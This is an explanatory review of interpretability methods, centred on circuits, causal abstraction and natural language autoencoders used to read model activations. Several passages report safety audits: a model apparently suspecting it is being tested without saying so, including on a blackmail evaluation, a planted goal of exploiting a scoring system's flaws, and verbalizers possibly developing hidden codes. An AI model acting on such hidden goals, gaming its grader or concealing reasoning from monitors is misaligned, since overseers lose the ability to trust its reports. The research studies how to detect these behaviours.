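Miller and colleagues confirmed that the ablation method can change which connections a circuit needs. They used a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because it was compiled from code instead of trained. It calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input, so the circuit needs this connection under zero ablation but not when its activations are replaced with those from another input. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model only because researchers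 had compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. All three recovered the reference circuit perfectly when it was defined with the same kind of ablation as the search used. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method, the prompts and the output measure.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers usually use a circuit diagram to claim both which parts of a model matter and what each part computes. Ablating everything outside the circuit doesn't test the second claim. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test. The researcher writes down which step each part is supposed to carry out, then makes every replacement of the model's activations that should be harmless if this hypothesis is true, and checks whether the model still performs as well.

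Suppose a small network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. The test allows two kinds of replacement:

- The activation of C can come from any other input.
- The activation of A can come from any input that gives the same result for A's supposed check, and likewise for B and D.

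Suppose that A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 3 *and the second is not*. The network still gives the right answer on every input, because B covers the cases that A leaves out. Ablating C changes nothing, so the circuit has perfect faithfulness. But on the input (5, 0, 7), the hypothesis allows A's activation to come from (8, 6, 4), whose first number is also greater than 3. A is off on (8, 6, 4) because 6 is greater than 3, and B is off because 0 is not. The network now answers "no" when it should answer "yes", which exposes the mistake in the hypothesis.

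Redwood Research prefers to replace a part's activations with its activations on other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because this keeps the normal range and variation of the part's activity and removes only its connection to the current input.

Causal scrubbing can still miss errors. A vague hypothesis, such as "the whole network computes the answer", allows almost no replacements and so passes easily. The test also checks only which inputs a part treats alike, so it cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis, as Redwood Research acknowledges.

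Average performance can also hide errors in an explanation. Suppose that A really checks whether the first number is greater than 5, and consider inputs whose first number is 4, 5, 6 or 7, equally often, and whose second is 0. The network is right on half of them. Swapping A's activations at random among these inputs changes the network's answer on half of them but leaves its average accuracy the same. Comparing the answers input by input would reveal the error.

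The full test can also require too much computation, because it treats every path through the network separately. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of 12 heads in each of 12 layers or skip the layer, which already makes 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths. Miller and colleagues left this kind of test out of their experiments and describe it as often intractable.

### A transcoder that memorises

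Circuits made of attention heads consist of the model's own parts, but a transcoder learns new parts that predict a layer's output, so it can introduce a mechanism that the model never had. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, shows this failure in a network simple enough to understand completely.

The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

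$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For −0.7, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.7. Olah trained a transcoder on inputs in which each entry was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. It learned almost exactly the right latents, one for each entry's positive values and one for its negative values.

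He then made one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur throughout the transcoder's training data. At a frequency of 5%, the transcoder developed a latent that responded specifically to *p* and produced the whole output for it. The ordinary latents for the first three entries stopped responding to *p*. The network does not treat *p* specially, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

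This happens because memorising *p* makes the transcoder sparser. The correct solution needs three active latents for *p*, and the memorising solution needs one. If *p* makes up a share *r* of the data and each active latent adds a penalty of λ, memorising reduces the average penalty by

$$r \times (3 - 1) \times \lambda = 2r\lambda$$

There is nothing to gain without repetition, because *r* is almost zero, or without a sparsity penalty, because λ is zero and three latents are penalized no more than one. Olah likewise found that the product of repetition and sparsity determined whether such latents formed.

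Simplified weights show what goes wrong on other inputs. Using only the first three entries, suppose the memorising latent adds ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) to each output. Suppose also that the latent for positive values of *x*₁ has become ReLU(*x*₁ − 0.6*x*₂ − 0.6*x*₃), with similar changes to the other two. For *p*, these three latents are off and the memorising latent adds 1 to each output, which is correct. The output for (1, 0, 0) is also still correct, but for (1, 1, 0) the transcoder returns (0.4, 0.4, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If few inputs have several active entries, such errors add little to the training loss. These weights also make errors when an entry is negative, so the change is worthwhile only if *p* is common enough.

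The outputs for *p* itself don't reveal the problem, but the Jacobian does. This is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three entries at *p*, the Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

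If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the network returns (1.1, 1, 1), while the transcoder returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The transcoder links the three entries, although the network computes each one separately.

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss. In this example the difference is 6, since six entries are 1 instead of 0. Computing full Jacobians for a real layer would be very expensive, so the method multiplies both by a random vector *v* and penalises the difference between the results:

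$$\lVert J_{\text{network}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert^2$$

This is equivalent, when averaged over many random vectors, to comparing the whole tables, apart from a constant factor. With the extra term, the memorising latent disappeared, but some ordinary latents were still slightly distorted.

Olah describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in all of it. A transcoder might satisfy the new term without learning the right mechanism, for example by adding barely active latents with large weights. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable in a model with superposition. If one feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, the Jacobian will include traces of the other features, which a good transcoder should ignore.

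A transcoder can diverge only so far from the model because it has to predict the correct output after every layer, much as a sorting program would be constrained if it had to match another program's list after every step. Models also memorise some text, and a latent that reflects this memorisation is accurate. If a latent responds to one frequently repeated passage, a researcher can remove the duplicates from the transcoder's training data and train it again. If the latent disappears, the repetition probably produced it. If it remains, repetition in the transcoder's training data doesn't explain it, though this doesn't prove that the model memorised the passage.

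### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

The transcoder's error on (1, 1, 0) shows that two mechanisms that agree on familiar inputs may differ on unfamiliar ones, which are often the inputs people want explained. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by building simplified versions of small transformers and testing them alongside the originals on new kinds of input.

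The researchers trained two-layer models to close brackets in strings such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, the second layer has to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open. An attention head computes its scores from two vectors, the query and the key. The researchers reduced these vectors to the few directions along which they varied most, which is a common way to make activations easier to examine.

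With only four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so an explanation based on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles them. The reduced vectors seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions that the model needed on new arrangements.

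Another simplification by Friedman and colleagues, which made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, had the opposite effect. This version matched the original on new arrangements, but on strings nested more deeply than those in training it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was about 75% accurate. A researcher who tested it only on new arrangements and then used it to predict accuracy on deeper nesting would therefore have overestimated the original's accuracy.

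The researchers also trained four-layer models on Java code. Simplifying one head at a time preserved more of the predictions on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for a head that helps copy words from earlier in the text. When predicting repeated words, the simplified model agreed with the original in 75% of cases on Java and in as few as 61% on another language. Deeper nesting made no noticeable difference to the code models, so the size of the gap depends on the task. These models are tiny, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for commercial language models. But the experiments show that agreement on familiar text doesn't guarantee agreement on other text.

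A good explanation should also predict something new. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. These results support the claim that the model detects repetition, but they are weaker evidence for the details of the circuit, because some heads behaved on these prompts in ways the original analysis had not covered.

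### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Causal abstraction is a general way to test whether a network carries out a given algorithm. A researcher matches each intermediate value in the algorithm with part of the network's activations, changes both in the same way, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. Geiger (2025) uses causal abstraction as a common framework for activation patching, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and several other methods.

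For the task with two names, the algorithm might store a single value that records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is "Juana". If the researcher replaces the stored value with ABAB, the algorithm answers "Kristi". She then makes the corresponding change in the network by copying in part of an activation from an ABAB prompt. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

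The order may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers train an alignment map that converts an activation into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between prompts and convert the result back. The map is usually linear, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be nonlinear, practically any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible answer. It also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

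An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Every prompt produces a different activation, so the map can identify the prompt and assign it the value that the algorithm would have calculated. After a swap, it can return whichever activation makes the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

In practice, the maps can reach 100% accuracy even when the network has learned nothing and can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible nonlinear maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. When the weights were random, accuracy on swaps from a held-out test set was 100% for every model size.

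Flexible maps can also hide differences between layers. On a separate task, judging whether pairs of inputs were equal, linear maps fitted two of the algorithms much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. A claim that a step happens in a particular layer may therefore depend on the kind of map used.

If the map is restricted to linear functions, the test can once again fail. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map reached nearly perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's improvement on the task. The restriction is reasonable if there is independent evidence that the model represents the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, a poor fit could mean either that the model doesn't carry out the algorithm or that it stores the value in another form. Sutter and colleagues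 know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Even the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

The nonlinear map also had low accuracy when tested on names that were absent from its training prompts, which suggests that it had learned about particular names rather than a general mechanism. A claim that a network carries out an algorithm is therefore much stronger if a linear map supports it, the fit holds for names the map has not seen, and the same procedure fails on a random network.

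## Checking explanations written in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), like a flexible alignment map, can add something that the network under study did not compute. It uses a whole language model to turn an activation into an explanation, and that model can write a convincing sentence whether or not the activation supports it.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May and applied it to three Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a token's embedding, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads these passages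 and produces a vector. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean of } \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the activation scaled to length 1, *z* is the verbalizer's text, and *R*(*z*) is the vector the reconstructor produces from *z*.

The verbalizer starts as an ordinary copy of the model, which was not trained to read a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so at first it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave it a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list, from the text alone, the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. After this training, the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in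 the activations.

Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructor turns each into a vector. If one description leads to a reconstruction error of 0.5 and another to 0.3, training makes text like the second more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from how it wrote after the warm start. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

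### What the training objective leaves out

The loss measures how closely the reconstructed vector matches the original, not whether the verbalizer's text is true. If the verbalizer wrote "Portuguese" for every passage about Korea and "Korean" for every passage about Portugal, the reconstructor would learn the swap and rebuild the activations perfectly from false statements. A false detail can also persist because it doesn't affect the reconstruction. If the reconstructor produces the same vector from "the user is called James" and "the user is called Anna", both statements receive the same reward.

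The loss doesn't even require readable text. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the variance explained went up. The warm start and the penalty keep the text in fluent English but don't make its claims more likely to be true.

The verbalizer can also add inferences that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation represents hospitals and night shifts but not nurses, a language model can easily mention a nurse. A linear probe is much less able to add information this way.

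### Activation oracles

Activation oracles also put activations into words, but they do so by answering a researcher's questions, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train them on activations from conversations where the answer is already known. An oracle lets a researcher ask about a specific property, but her question may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian could guess instead of reading the activation. The oracles they trained confidently made up reasons, and rewording a question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. They trained these oracles on a single, narrow dataset, so better ones may be more reliable. Still, an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted gives stronger evidence than an oracle that was asked about it.

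### How many of the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model split each explanation into claims and check them against the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. Other researchers later reported that the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about entities and 24% about details. At those rates, an explanation that makes one claim about a theme, two about entities and three about details would have about two supported claims.

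Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout reinforcement learning, even as reconstruction improved.

A claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. To measure this, the researchers compared the explanation of each text's final token with explanations of the tokens just before it. But a repeated claim can easily be false. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are true, and that true claims recur 60% of the time and false ones 20%. Then 18 true claims and 14 false ones recur, so a repeated claim has only a 56% chance of being true. Neighbouring activations also have much in common, so whatever caused the verbalizer's error at one token may cause the same error at the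 next.

The reconstructor gives a weaker signal. When the researchers deleted single claims, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text worsened it more than removing an unrelated false claim. These differences appeared on average but were too noisy to judge individual claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the same order would be expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, because true claims tend to be the closest.

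### Looking for private codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code, in which the words carry information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so the NLA's explanations probably didn't carry hidden information in their exact wording or the order of their points.

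This test can't rule out a code that works through meaning. In the Korea and Portugal example, a French translation would still name the wrong country, and the reconstructor could still decode it. The researchers also found that rewriting explanations to remove contradictory claims made reconstruction substantially worse, which fits this possibility. At least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so some of the false text may have been useful to the reconstructor, although the rewriting also removed other information.

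Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where every fact was known. All five standard training runs produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto gave the same explanations to a separately trained reconstructor. For the facts affected by codes, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims continued to matter. An independent reconstructor is therefore a better test for codes than a paraphrase, although nobody has shown that large NLAs develop such codes.

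### The replies in Russian

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian. Long before the reply began, the NLA explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker.

The prompt's mention of vodka does not seem to account for this, because "Russian" appeared in explanations of tokens before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted mentions of languages in the explanations of five conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the language of the coming reply appeared early and persistently in the explanations, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

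The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This is a good way to use an NLA. The researchers relied on a theme that recurred across many tokens and used the other languages as a control. They also used the theme to make a prediction they could check without trusting the NLA's text. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would most directly test whether those examples caused the replies.

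In a second case from the audit, a check supported only part of an explanation. A rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. An attribution graph supported this, with latents for "ends in 91" active on the original problem. The NLA text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph doesn't test either reading.

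### Starting an NLA on false descriptions

The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write what Claude guesses about a text. In summer 2026, another research group tested how much these guesses matter by changing them. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With normal descriptions, their NLA explained 70% of the variance, compared with Anthropic's 75%.

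The researchers first added one sentence to every description in the warm start: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to end every explanation with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation, so dropping it left more tokens for useful content.

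Next, they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 1,000 explanations contained two mentions of Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it.

In the third experiment, the researchers told Claude to write false statements related to the passage. They trained one NLA on these statements and compared it with the normal one. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims each NLA made about 1,000 new texts. The researchers call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, since nobody knows what is true of the underlying computation.

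| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the difference in reconstruction between the two NLAs, but their plausibility still differed by a factor of ten. It also made the normal NLA less plausible than it was after the warm start. Judged only by variance explained, the two NLAs would have seemed about equally good.

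The researchers suggest two reasons. One is that a few true statements may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last token of the passage correctly. Earlier work found that the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes this token, matters far more to the reconstruction than the other paragraphs. An NLA trained only on such final paragraphs explained 67% of the variance.

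The other is that the false statements varied systematically with the passage, so the reconstructor could learn which falsehoods went with which texts. This would also explain why the false descriptions survived when the sentence about Carthage did not, since that sentence was the same for every passage.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual data, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to larger NLAs. The claims from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were far more accurate, although it explained less of the variance (0.61). This also suggests that variance explained is a poor guide to whether an NLA's claims are true.

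### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld suggest a way to understand these results by imagining an explanation that makes two claims: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to identify the activation, the reconstruction will be just as good when the second is missing or replaced by another claim that leads to the same vector. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

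*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this difference on a published NLA for a Qwen2.5-7B model. In the test, the reconstructor turned two competing explanations into vectors and picked the one closer to the real activation. This should be easier for the reconstructor than for a human reader, who never sees the activation. The reconstructor picked the original explanation in all 320 comparisons with an explanation from a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The 95% interval for the second result was 47% to 73%, which is compatible with guessing.

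Changing one claim increased the reconstruction's error, measured as the angle between the vectors, by an average of only 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and an explanation from another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanation was true, because the comparison had no right answer if the original claim was false. If only 20% of the original claims were true, and the reconstructor was always right about those and guessed on the rest, it would be right 60% of the time, close to the observed result. The angles make this unlikely, because a fifth of the claims would have to account for the whole effect, and even then each would change the error by only about 0.3 degrees. The test also covered only claims about the conversation, not claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

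Dingeto reached a similar conclusion by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time in explanations from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes clearly lowered the reconstruction score. In a control, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, but even if it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be below 8%. Probes on the same model recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general topic. So the activation may lack many of the details, and the verbalizer may be making them up.

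### Editing an explanation to steer the model

Since the reconstructor turns text into vectors, a researcher can edit an explanation and use the result to change the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and which Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two vectors, the steered activation is

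$$h + \alpha \, \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where α sets the strength. With enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". Steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the vector rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on this model.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers led to a penalty, and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could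 not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

They conclude that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt with that content. On this reading, steering could work even if the original explanation were wrong. One control would be to make the same edit in an explanation of an unrelated activation and steer with the resulting vector. If that vector worked equally well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can produce useful steering vectors, but not that the verbalizer had described the original activation correctly.

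### Claims about what a model believes

Safety researchers would most like to use NLAs to detect what a model doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each Claude Opus 4.6 response and counted the response as "aware" if the NLA explanation of any of them referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses met this standard, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations also met it, and both were about designing evaluations.

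A rule that flags a response if even one of 50 explanations mentions a test will produce some false alarms. If one explanation in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and such errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Comparisons between conditions are more informative than any single percentage. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

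Šekrst and Geld object that these results don't show that the model holds a belief. An activation that represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would probably change in the same way. Their objection is hard to answer with the existing experiments, but the results do show that the NLA text follows some real difference between the conditions. That may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know which evaluations look artificial to the model.

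The measure can also miss cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it showed less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, and even tokens next to the written suspicion had explanations that didn't mention it. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens to write, so explaining every token of a long conversation is rarely practical.

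### Whether NLAs help auditors

Text with many false details can still help an auditor identify a model's goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted goal of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could identify this goal without any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. But they gave no benefit when agents could search only the part of the data that described the flaws, because a simple search found the answer. They also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

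The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned from the same documents about the flaws. When it wrote about the flaws, it may have drawn on that knowledge rather than on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor looking for a lead, but someone who wants to know what the model represented at a given moment should check whether the same phrases appear in explanations of unrelated activations.

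In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that NLAs read activations. They added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman", and gave the result to published NLAs for four open models. The explanations named the target word ("queen" in this example) 80 to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Association with the added word, "woman", doesn't fully explain this, because the combined activation still led to the target 77 to 82% of the time in cases where the added word's activation alone never did. No passage of text had produced these combined activations, so the verbalizer must have used the vector. The result covers only single words, so it gives little support to detailed claims about a model's reasoning.

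In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs reveal information that a model can't report itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. It is therefore worth checking what a stronger model can infer from the same text before crediting an NLA with a discovery.

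NLAs did worse on questions about why a model gave an answer. In one test, Qwen3-8B saw multiple-choice questions with a mark beside one option, and on the last question the marked option was wrong. A judge used the NLA text to decide whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and changes to the method did not help. Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

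### Attempts at repair

Bazzani and Mossing tried to make NLAs more accurate by giving the verbalizer activations from many layers and from earlier tokens, which might contain some of the missing information. They also rewarded claims that another language model judged true. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, because a vague claim is less likely to be judged false than a specific one. For example, an explanation of a passage about a Korean language programme referred to an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". When they used the reward only for a short final stage, the claims became substantially more accurate with little increase in vagueness, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

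All the test scores improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but some scores fell, including those for identifying a book's period and for naming a method that could solve a maths problem. The verbalizer may have replaced information that auditors want with information that helps the reconstructor more. Denamganaï suggests adding a reward for distinguishing true explanations from similar false ones, which would address the problem more directly.

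Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead. Small linear classifiers train alongside the model and keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. A separate probe can then check what the NLA text claims about those facts. In a small Pythia model, such a probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the special training. The verbalizer still conveyed the facts only in part. Someone must also choose the facts in advance and control the model's training, so this approach can't help a reader who receives an explanation of a finished model.

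### How to read an NLA explanation

Suppose an auditor receives this explanation of one token, invented for illustration: "The user is a nurse in Kazan asking about sleeping tablets. The model suspects a safety test and is giving a cautious answer to satisfy the grader." She could check it as follows.

1. Separate the claims. "Nurse", "Kazan" and "sleeping tablets" are about the conversation. The suspicion of a test is about what the model represents, and satisfying the grader is about why it acts.
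2. Check the claims about the conversation. If the user asked about sleeping tablets but never mentioned a job or a city, two of the three are unsupported. Šekrst and Geld recommend carrying the error rate over to the claims that nobody can check, as the least error to expect. The real rate for claims about motives could be higher or lower, but there is no reason to assume that they are more accurate.
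3. Generate more explanations, both for the same token and for its neighbours. "Kazan" may disappear while the safety test recurs. As with automated interpretability scores, a single draw can mislead.
4. Run the NLA on similar conversations that are not tests. If it mentions a test in 30 of 50 explanations here and in 28 of 50 there, the phrase is probably a habit of the verbalizer.
5. Give the conversation to a strong language model without the NLA text. If it also concludes that the prompt looks like a test, the auditor has learned that the suspicion is reasonable, but not yet that the audited model has it.
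6. Test the remaining claims by another method. If the model is cautious because of a grader, its answer should change when she removes the signs of a test and keeps the medical question the same. If the answer stays equally cautious, the claim about its motive is probably wrong, even if the model does represent a test.
7. Match the amount of checking to the use. A recurring theme is reason enough to search the training data, as it was with the Russian replies. A claim that the model deceived its grader should pass a test on the model itself before it goes into an audit report.

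Even if none of the explanations mentions a test, the model may still suspect that it is being tested. The NLA is applied to only some of the tokens and usually to a single layer, and on the blackmail evaluation it missed suspicions that the model had written down.

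## Trying the tool on problems with known answers

Even after those checks, an auditor doesn't know what the model represents, so she can't say how often an NLA is right. To measure a tool's accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Korznikov and colleagues made such a case for SAEs by inventing 3,200 features. To test a tool that explains a computation, researchers need a whole network with a known mechanism, or a model with a deliberately planted behaviour.

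### Networks compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes a feed-forward layer, and an operation that selects some tokens and averages over them becomes an attention head. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable.

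One of their programs calculates the share of characters so far that are x, the task that Miller and colleagues used to test circuits. For the input "xacx", a feed-forward layer marks each x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these marks over the characters up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the averages. A tool that locates the calculation in other parts of the network is wrong.

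Compiled networks are much simpler than trained ones, with most weights and activations at zero and no features in superposition. Reading one neuron at a time would therefore work well on them but fail on a language model. Lindner and colleagues made their networks less simple by training a linear map that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped features they didn't need and stored less important ones in superposition, but parts of the network that the program never used stayed at zero.

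### Networks trained to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained ordinary-looking networks to carry out a chosen circuit. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 small transformers. The circuits for 85 of them come from compiled programs, and the circuit for the last is a simplified version of the one for the task with Mary and John.

The training builds on the swaps used in causal abstraction. The researchers assign each step of the program to a part of the network. They swap a step's value between two inputs, make the same swap in the network, and train the network to match the program's answer. An earlier version of this method swapped only the assigned parts, so it could miss other parts that affect the output. Suppose the program returns 3*x* + 2. Part A, the assigned part, computes 3*x*, while parts B and C add *x* and −*x*, which cancel out. Swapping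 A always gives the right result, so the network passes. But if *x* is 1 and B's value comes from an input of 5, the network returns 3 + 5 − 1 + 2 = 9 instead of 5.

Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also swapping the unassigned parts during training and penalising any change in the answer. They trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. The resulting networks' weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks.

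Even these circuits are true only under certain tests. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros (zero ablation) instead of swapping them, parts outside the circuit did affect the output. Training allows those parts to contribute a constant, and zero ablation removes this constant, but swapping preserves it. The researchers concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

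### Scoring a tool against the known circuit

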